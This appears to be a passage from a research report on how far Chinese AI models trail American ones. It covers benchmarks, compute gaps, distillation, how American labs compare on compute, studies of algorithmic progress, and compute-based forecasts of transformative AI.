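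Other observers were more cautious. The newsletter Interconnects put the new gap at three to five months, down from six to nine months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months. He thought K3 would probably do better on benchmarks than in practice, partly because its published scores came from runs at maximum effort, where it generates far more text per answer than rival models do in similar tests.

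The choice of tests again explains much of the disagreement. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic tasks, and none covers hacking, biology or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

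The largest gap appeared in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes ran only a few tests. They also disabled the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what customers can get from them. UK AISI has also found that open models trail further on other work than on its narrow hacking tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open models generalize less well than closed ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral judge, but the private tests of DeepSeek V4 suggest the same.

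K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same size and uses 104 billion of them, called active parameters, to process each token, or piece of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. If K3 also has 104 billion active parameters and was trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, its main training run took about 1 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be three to eight times as much as Kimi K2 and a fiftieth to a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4, an American model a year older. The calculation excludes reinforcement learning, which could add a good deal.

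K3 nearly matched American models on general rankings, but this seems not to have lasted. In July it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where scaling01 measured a lag of six weeks. By early December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

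### Why the lag is months and not years

Chinese models trail by only months largely because the frontier moves fast. If software progress is shared, the lag formula gives seven to ten months for a tenfold compute gap, which is close to what researchers measure. When the frontier speeds up, the same capability gap becomes a shorter lag. According to Epoch AI, models without long reasoning improved by only 6 ECI points a year. At that pace an 8-point gap is a lag of 16 months, while at the present pace it is seven. China's lag was 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and has been much shorter since. The faster frontier could explain that drop even if Chinese models gained nothing in relative capability. This weakens the objection that export controls must have failed because the lag shrank while they were in force.

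The formula gives such a short lag only if followers get new methods soon after the leader. They learn some methods from publications, but they can also catch up without them. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1 and hid the model's full reasoning from users, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model within months. Once o1 had shown that long reasoning worked, other developers could concentrate their experiments on it and skip approaches that fail. DeepSeek then published its own method, which spared the next followers even more work.

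Chinese developers are also good engineers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot's figure that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. But there is little sign that Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones at the same date. When CAISI looked for an American model with V4's abilities and a similar price, it found GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that OpenAI was already selling. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above. Good engineering probably lets Chinese developers keep pace with growth in software efficiency, which is all the formula requires.

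A shortage of chips also limits a country's AI industry more than it limits any one training run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 160,000 H100s for three months. That is half the chips of an average top-five Chinese developer, but only 5% of those of an average top-five American developer. The Chinese developer could complete the run if its chips were close enough together, but would have only half its chips left for experiments, automated researchers and customers. The compute gap may therefore matter more once AI does most of the research, because research will then need large numbers of chips all the time.

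Some of the lag may have nothing to do with chips. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, released its open model Ergo in December 2026. According to EconoTimes, Ergo matched Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks with a lag of 177 days. Amazon aimed for a cheap model and probably didn't use all the compute it could have. Even so, an American company with no trouble buying chips was about as far behind as Chinese developers are.

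### Why followers catch up with old models

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how capabilities can spread quickly while the leaders stay ahead. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware lower the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. More developers can then afford that level (the access effect), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

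Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold in a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can then train a model as good as the leader's from the year before. But the leader, with the same chips as before, can now train a model that would have taken ten times as much compute a year earlier, so it keeps its tenfold advantage in compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors in compute will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that governments have a limited time to prepare before many others have these capabilities.

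DeepSeek V4 fits this account well, since it reached GPT-5's level when OpenAI already had GPT-5.5. The mathematics contests are an exception that the argument can explain, because once a model solves nearly every problem, more compute no longer helps and followers catch up. The leader keeps its advantage only in work where a better model is still useful, which surely includes AI research.

The argument also depends on who benefits from efficiency gains. If a leader keeps its methods secret, the performance effect is larger for the leader and the lag grows. Distillation shrinks the lag because it helps only followers.

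### The distillation dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

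Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). It is a standard technique, and not in itself illegal, but that doesn't answer the American companies' complaint that their terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train V3 contained some.

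The important question for forecasts is how much distillation helps. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The best evidence that distillation matters comes from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation have become more effective, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The poor hacking results of Moonshot's K3 are also consistent with reliance on distillation. American companies block much hacking work in their public models, so a developer that relied on distillation would find little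 to copy. The Decoder raises this possibility, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking.

The numbers for DeepSeek suggest that distillation played a smaller role. Even if each of its 150,000 exchanges with Claude had run to 10,000 words, the total would be about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train V3. That makes it hard to credit DeepSeek's abilities mainly to Claude, but it isn't conclusive, because a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a good deal in the last stages of training. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain that, but so could training aimed at the skills the index tests.

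Distillation probably shortens the lag by months but isn't the main reason the lag is short. If it shortens the lag by about five months, which is consistent with Ho's low-confidence guess, American safeguards against distillation could matter more than the rule on overseas chips, which would add about six weeks to the lag for China as a whole.

### Moonshot's expected delay

The rule could delay individual companies much more. Moonshot usually makes a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Z.AI was already late, and the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond.

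Doubling the time between releases increases a developer's average lag but does not double it. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier when it appears. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows to 11 months just before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one a year, and each is still only five months behind at release, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11, an increase of three months. China's lag would increase by less, because other Chinese developers release models in between.

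K3 came out in July 2026, so at the usual pace Moonshot's next major model is due around January 2027. If the interval doubles, it will appear in July 2027 or later. A release in the first months of 2027 that kept K3's distance from the frontier would count against the forecast, but only if Moonshot had lost access to its overseas chips. If it still rented them under license or through intermediaries, the forecast would remain untested. The next model's capability matters as much as its date, because a model that arrived on time but much further behind the frontier would amount to a delay.

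The trends that scaling01 fitted in July, four months before the rule, provide a second test. If those trends continue, Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level around March 7, 2027, with a 90% band from December 28, 2026 to June 18, 2027. If a Chinese model reaches that level by March, on private as well as public tests, the loss of overseas chips will have had little effect by then. If none has by late June, something will have slowed Chinese developers down.

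Either the rule or the safeguards against distillation could explain that, since both tightened in the same autumn. Comparing developers could help separate the two effects. DeepSeek has trained its models in China, so the rule should hurt Moonshot more than DeepSeek, whereas better safeguards should slow every developer in proportion to how much it distilled.

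## American labs compared: whether more compute has meant better models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI face no export controls, and they recruit from the same pool of researchers. If compute largely decides how good a lab's models are, those with more compute should generally have better models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The table gives the estimates for all five labs at the end of 2025, covering research, training and service to customers. It also gives each lab's position in agentic coding, where a model does software work over many steps by itself, based on a brief assessment by Epoch AI in May 2026. The two scores are from SWE-bench Pro, a test built on real software projects, as PitchBook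 (2026) reported them in June.

| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Agentic coding, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Top two (GPT-5.5: 58.6%) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Behind the top two |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Top two (Opus 4.8: 69.2%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Trying to catch up |
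| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Outside the top two |

The labs' ranking by compute only loosely matches their ranking by model quality. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute but the better coding model. Even if Meta and xAI ranked fourth and fifth, two random orderings of five labs would agree at least this well about one time in nine. The comparison also covers only coding, and Google may have had more compute than OpenAI.

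A bigger problem is that the gaps are small. OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as xAI, which at the illustrative rates used earlier puts xAI four and a half months behind. By the same calculation, Anthropic is less than two months behind. A lab can gain or lose that much in the rankings just by releasing a model early or late.

### Three labs with different histories

xAI gained ground through a large buildout. The company was new in 2023, and by the end of 2025 its Colossus data centers in Memphis held about 550,000 H100 equivalents. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, count it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers of well-known, high-performing models released by March 2025. A newcomer could hardly have managed this without a great many chips, but the chips did not give xAI a lasting lead.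 Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for the compute that went into them, and in 2026 xAI agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

Meta fell behind despite having ample compute, but its researchers may have had too little of it until late 2025, rather than having used it badly. The company reportedly considered abandoning its open-weight model Llama 4 Behemoth in favor of a closed one, and in spring 2026 it was spending heavily to catch up. It owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. But in mid-2025 about half of its chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for users, and it made frontier AI its priority only late that year.

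Anthropic led in coding with less compute than OpenAI, but it was quickly closing the compute gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, or 54% of OpenAI's total, and 68% of OpenAI's total a year later. The comparison can support either side of the debate over whether compute matters, depending on whether one emphasizes Anthropic's smaller total or its faster growth.

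Revenue from successful models also pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it reportedly doubled its compute spending from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Anthropic soon has both the most compute and the best models, it will have that compute partly because of its models' success.

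### How labs divide their compute

A lab's total compute is a poor measure of how much its researchers have to work with. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, nearly three-quarters of its reported $6.8 billion cloud bill. In 2025 the bill rose to $16.3 billion, but customers used about half of the compute. OpenAI's total compute spending therefore grew 2.4-fold, while its spending on R&D compute grew only about 1.6-fold, to roughly $8 billion.

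Anthropic spent a larger share of its cloud bill on research than OpenAI did. According to figures that Epoch AI takes from press reports, Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was $6.8 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to training its models. The $4.1 billion was half of OpenAI's R&D spending, while the total bill was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic had about 74% as much data center power as OpenAI, according to an internal OpenAI memo, and Epoch AI's chip estimates give a ratio of 68%. At the illustrative rates, a ratio of 42% means a lag of almost four months, and a ratio of 74% means a lag of a little over one month.

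Counting a parent company's chips would mislead even more, since DeepMind used perhaps a third of Google's.

Most R&D compute goes to experiments and other preparatory work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million. Most of the rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and basic research. The shares at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

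A lab that knew exactly what OpenAI had learned could in principle have repeated OpenAI's 2024 training runs for a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending, which helps explain how a follower can keep up with a much smaller budget. Denain and Wu reason that followers would put a larger share of their compute into final runs, because they can skip some of the exploratory work. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

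### How much of performance compute explains

Statistical studies can draw on far more cases, because they compare models instead of labs. Mertens and colleagues collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

**ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder**

The score is the share of questions, corrected for guessing, that a model gets right on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures what a lab does consistently better or worse than others, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title. The remainder is whatever sets one model apart from its lab's other models.

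By this equation, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 76%. The effect is weaker among the larger models of the main developers, where the score would rise only to about 61%. Extra compute may help large models less, or the difference could come from errors in the data. Companies disclose least about their largest models, and random errors in the compute figures would make the effect look smaller than it is.

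Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models. Among models from the same lab, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. This spread is much larger than any compute gap between the five American labs, so one good or bad model can easily hide the effect of a lab's compute.

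#### At the frontier

Mertens and colleagues' best-known result is that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their data, with GPT-4.5, the best late one. The score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3.

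Compute contributes so much here partly because the paper compares Llama 2 with GPT-4.5. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, four months after OpenAI's stronger GPT-4, so it was not at the frontier. For GPT-4.5's training compute, the paper uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a later model. Together, these choices give a 5,000-fold increase in compute in 19 months. At the long-run trend of fivefold a year, frontier training compute would have grown about 13-fold in that time, and compute's contribution would have been about 0.9, not much more than that of shared progress.

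The general finding is more reliable than the percentage. Compute remains the main driver of frontier performance when the analysis leaves out all 16 models with outside estimates and, less strongly, when it adds ten reasoning models. The main sample excludes those ten because nobody knows how much compute they use while answering.

#### Differences in technique

The study is of little use for ranking the five labs by technique. Its published coefficients imply that Meta needed about 5 times less compute than small developers to reach a given score, Google 6 times less, Anthropic 9, OpenAI 10 and xAI 13. The margins of error for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are so wide that their true advantage could be zero. xAI's first place also conflicts with Ho's judgment that its recent models were inefficient.

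Technique has a clearer effect on small models. Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest advantages, about 60-fold each. Microsoft's Phi models were trained largely on synthetic data, though, so some of the compute behind them may have gone into the larger models that generated that data, and the study does not count that compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of about 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with lab technique and shared progress contributing about equally. Such savings let followers match older models.

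### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

Shared progress affects the follower's lag because the lag formula adds it to compute growth. The usual estimates treat it as a multiplier that is the same for everyone. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models* to estimate a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain. They replaced individual components of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Together, the improvements they tested, including the Transformer itself, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 compared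 with the LSTM, an older design, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7.

The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating the team's measurements to the large runs of 2023 gives an algorithmic gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move from the LSTM to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about 20% of all algorithmic gains. In runs of 10¹⁶ operations, total algorithmic progress may have been just 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

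The weak point is that the conclusion extrapolates to runs around 100,000 times larger than the largest experiments, which used about 10¹⁸ operations. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷. The LSTM might also have done better if it had been tuned as much as Transformers have been over the years.

The experiments also leave out training data, which may matter more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selected data helps large models less, because a large model can learn from mediocre text too. If so, better data would favor small developers, while better designs favor large ones.

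The estimates differ mainly in the size of the runs and the kinds of progress that they cover:

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Large runs, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Runs of 10¹⁶ operations | 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Runs of 10¹⁹ operations, including data | 1.6× |
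| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2023 to early 2025 | 3.5× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including work after the main run | 10× |

The annual rate of 3.5 comes from spreading a 7.5-fold gain evenly over about 20 months. It happens to match the illustrative rate used earlier but only weakly supports it, because the whole gain came between the first and second of the study's three periods. The estimate shows no further shared progress from then until early 2025.

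If much of the measured software progress came from running the Transformer at larger scale, the lag formula counts it twice, as both compute growth and software growth. The leader and the follower both already use Transformers, so neither can gain more by switching to them. If shared software progress is a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 3.5, a tenfold compute gap causes a lag of 14 months rather than 10. Chinese models have recently trailed by less than 14 months, which suggests that the software gains of the past two years did not come mainly from scale. Better data, reasoning and distillation are more likely sources.

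### Shrinking gaps in capability

Other work from the same research group at MIT appears to point the opposite way. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer whose budget never grows will almost match the leader in the end. They start from a standard scaling law:

**loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155**

C is effective compute, and loss measures how badly a model predicts text. No amount of compute brings loss below 1.7. Both developers start with $1,000 for training. For both, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, but only the leader increases its spending, by a factor of 3.6 a year. The difference in loss grows for 3.3 years and then shrinks toward zero, because the leader's loss can't fall much further as it nears 1.7.

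However, the follower's lag in years keeps growing even as the difference in loss disappears. In this model, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the follower's fourfold. A level that the leader reaches after three years takes the follower almost six, and one that the leader reaches after six takes the follower more than eleven and a half. With a constant tenfold compute gap instead of a fixed budget, the difference in loss would shrink by about a third each year, while the lag would stay at ten and a half months. The narrowing gap in loss therefore does not change forecasts of when a follower reaches a given milestone.

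The argument also conflicts with the evidence on scale. A developer with $1,000 can afford only small runs, where algorithms seem to have improved much more slowly than 2.8-fold a year. If the follower's algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in small runs, while the leader's still improve 2.8-fold, the difference in loss peaks after 4.2 years instead of 3.3, and the peak is about three-quarters larger. The difference still disappears eventually, but by then AI may already have automated much of AI research.

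This conclusion conflicts less with that of Mertens and colleagues than it appears to, because a single equation can produce both. They estimate that a tenfold advantage in compute always multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2. When the leader scores 69%, the follower scores 50%, a gap of 19 points. When the leader scores 98%, the follower scores about 96%. The gap is then only about 2 points, even though the leader's advantage in odds is unchanged and the follower still makes about twice as many mistakes.

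In real data, too, whether the gap appears to narrow depends on how models are compared. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that cheap models, priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, had nearly caught up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out when a performance gap between AI developers must close. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, developers whose compute grows slowly eventually match those whose compute grows quickly. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly.

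METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, has no such limit. Suppose one mistake ruins a task of many steps. A model that fails at 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. Halving its failure rate to 0.5% would double that length to 138 steps, but would raise its score on a test of single steps only from 99% to 99.5%.

Fogelson and colleagues assume that at least some progress reaches everyone and note that secrecy could slow the followers considerably. They also warn that a gap that eventually closes can widen for years first.

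AI research has both fixed milestones and open-ended progress. A follower whose effective compute keeps growing will reach a fixed milestone, such as replacing a lab's coding staff, but later than the leader. Research speed has no obvious limit, so a leader with more compute could stay faster long after both have passed that milestone.

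## Early compute-based forecasts: biological anchors, Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers published three models that use projections of compute to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Each follows only the largest AI project and leaves out rivals, but includes a number for how much compute one project can gather. Changing that number shows how far a compute gap could move the date when transformative AI first arrives.

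### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released the first of these models in a 2020 post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that many of the estimates were still in flux. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained such a system, so she treated the human brain as a "proof of concept", as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report. A brain becomes generally intelligent after a finite amount of computation, and Cotra used different ways of counting that computation as "biological anchors" for how much a machine would need.

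One of the six anchors is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up, which is about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra assumed that machines would learn less efficiently than children, which raised the median for this anchor to about 10²⁸. A second anchor counts the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution, and a third sets the model's size by the amount of information in the human genome. The remaining three assume a neural network that computes about as much per second as a brain. They differ in how far ahead the network must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Longer horizons take more compute because each training example takes longer.

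Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. It spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

The second half of the model gives the year when someone could afford the training run. That happens when

**spending × operations per dollar × software efficiency ≥ requirement with 2020 methods**

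Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's main settings. In 2025, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the run uses about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. After that, spending on the largest run doubles every 2.5 years, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and better software halves the compute needed for transformative AI every 2 to 3.5 years. With her best-guess settings, the chance that someone can afford to train transformative AI is 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050.

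A developer's share of compute could enter Cotra's model through the cost of the largest training run, and a country's share through the ceiling on that cost, which she set at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest national economy. She didn't need to model rivals because she was estimating when anyone could afford to train transformative AI. One could add a rival as a second buyer with less money, but it would have the same prices and software as the first. The model therefore assumes that every improvement reaches everyone immediately.

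The ceiling would understate today's compute gap between the United States and China. At market exchange rates, China's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's. If both countries spent 1% of GDP on one training run, China could afford a given run only about nine months after the United States. The actual compute gap is about tenfold, and its causes, such as export controls, do not depend directly on GDP.

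### If the largest project had a tenth of the compute

Suppose the largest project has only a tenth of the compute that Cotra assumed, but everything still grows at her rates. The lag formula used earlier gives the delay, counted here in doublings. If the requirement halves every three years, near the middle of her range, effective compute doubles 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/3 = 1.13 times a year. A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, so

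**delay = 3.32 / 1.13 = 2.9 years**

The two ends of her range for software give 2.6 and 3.1 years. Her median date of 2050 would move to about 2053.

The delay is longer if spending has already reached its ceiling. Cotra expected spending to double every two years until 2040, from $1 billion to about $180 billion, and then to slow as it approached the ceiling. Once it reached the ceiling, it would grow by only 3% a year, along with the economy. A tenfold shortfall would then take 4.3 years to make up, or 7.5 years if software had also stopped improving.

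These are delays to the date when transformative AI first arrives. If the leader had the assumed compute and only a rival had a tenth of it, the rival would lag the leader by the same three or four years.

### The same model with other forecasters' inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much Cotra's result depends on her settings. It used answers from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about catastrophic risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 30 of these answered the questions on compute prices, spending and software. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and kept her distribution for the compute requirement.

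| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Software halves the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that someone can afford the run by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
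| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

The median moved by 40 years, and the range around it runs from about 2065 with the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs to after 2100 with their most conservative ones.

Little of the 40-year difference comes from the size of the first training run. Multiplying the superforecasters' cost by their operations per dollar gives a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 155 times smaller than Cotra's. At Cotra's growth rates, closing that gap takes about six years, so most of the other 34 must come from slower growth. Hadshar likewise identifies the doubling time of spending as the largest single cause of the difference and the halving time of prices as the other main one.

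A constant tenfold gap in compute therefore matters much less to these forecasts than a lasting difference in growth rates. Two developers might start level and share all their software, but one doubles its spending every 2.5 years, as Cotra expected, and the other every 8.4 years, as the superforecasters expected. After 12 years, the first would have ten times as much compute, and the gap would keep widening.

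The superforecasters expected faster software progress than Cotra, which at first offsets much of their pessimism about spending and chip prices. But Cotra's model limits how far software can reduce the compute requirement. At the superforecasters' rates, a tenfold cut in available compute delays the date by 3.4 years while software is still improving. Once software stops improving, the same cut delays it by about nine years, because spending grows and chip prices fall so slowly.

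Some of the differences in the table reflect different questions. The superforecasters forecast retail chip prices, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters also forecast software progress only to 2030 and only for image recognition. Neither forecast has been especially accurate. By 2023, the largest known training run had cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, and compute was cheaper than either had forecast. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model, is 20 times what the superforecasters forecast for the largest run of 2024 and about an eighth of what Cotra forecast for 2025.

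In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The 2090 date is therefore not their own prediction, and they evidently disagreed with other parts of the model besides its growth rates.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, AI does not affect the growth rates. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. Unlike Cotra's, his model also covers takeoff.

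Davidson's median estimate is that AI able to do every cognitive task as well as a human professional would require 10³⁶ operations with 2020 methods. His best guess is that AI able to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need one ten-thousandth as many. Between these two points in his model, each increase in effective compute automates more tasks, including some in the design of chips and AI software. Chips and software improve faster as research spending rises, though each further gain is harder to find. Spending also rises because investors see that AI is becoming valuable.

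The feedback is modest at first. Davidson estimates that progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.3 if AI automates 20% of AI research, and by about 1.8 if it automates 40%. But the effect grows, and in simulations it shortens the period between 20% and 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected this period to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. He was not confident in this estimate, and put a 25% chance on the period taking less than one year and a 20% chance on it taking more than ten.

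Davidson's model accounts for a developer's share of compute through the fraction of the world's chips that one training run uses. If the largest run goes from using 1% of the world's chips to 10%, its compute grows tenfold without any new chips. Davidson considered this kind of growth central to any takeoff of less than a year, but noted that it can't continue for long because no run can use more than all the chips. Dividing the same chips equally among ten projects would leave the largest run with a tenth of the compute.

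Davidson's model uses world totals for research spending, which were roughly $100 billion a year on hardware and $20 billion on AI software at the time. It does not divide this spending among competitors, so the largest project in effect benefits from every discovery. In the model, dividing the chips among ten projects would shrink the largest training run but would not slow research. This probably understates the effect of dividing compute, because AI researchers also need chips for experiments. Current models of automated research include this need explicitly.

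Davidson's figures give a rough idea of how far behind a rival would be during takeoff. If effective compute grows 10,000-fold in three years, it grows tenfold about every nine months. A rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute, growing at the same rate, would be nine months behind. If the share of tasks that can be automated rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase, the rival could automate about 80% of tasks when the leader reached 100%. In a one-year takeoff, the rival would be only three months behind, but it would still be at about 80% when the leader reached 100%.

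The compute requirement affects how long takeoff lasts as well as when it starts. If Davidson lowered his median estimate of the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, his probability of a takeoff shorter than one year would rise from 25% to 40%.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, models AI development as part of the world economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which produce more capable AI. AI then does a growing share of human work, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

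An imaginary planner runs this economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. Rapid expansion is expensive because chip factories are hard to build quickly. Chips wear out at about 30% a year. Hardware research improves only newly bought chips, while software research also improves those already in use.

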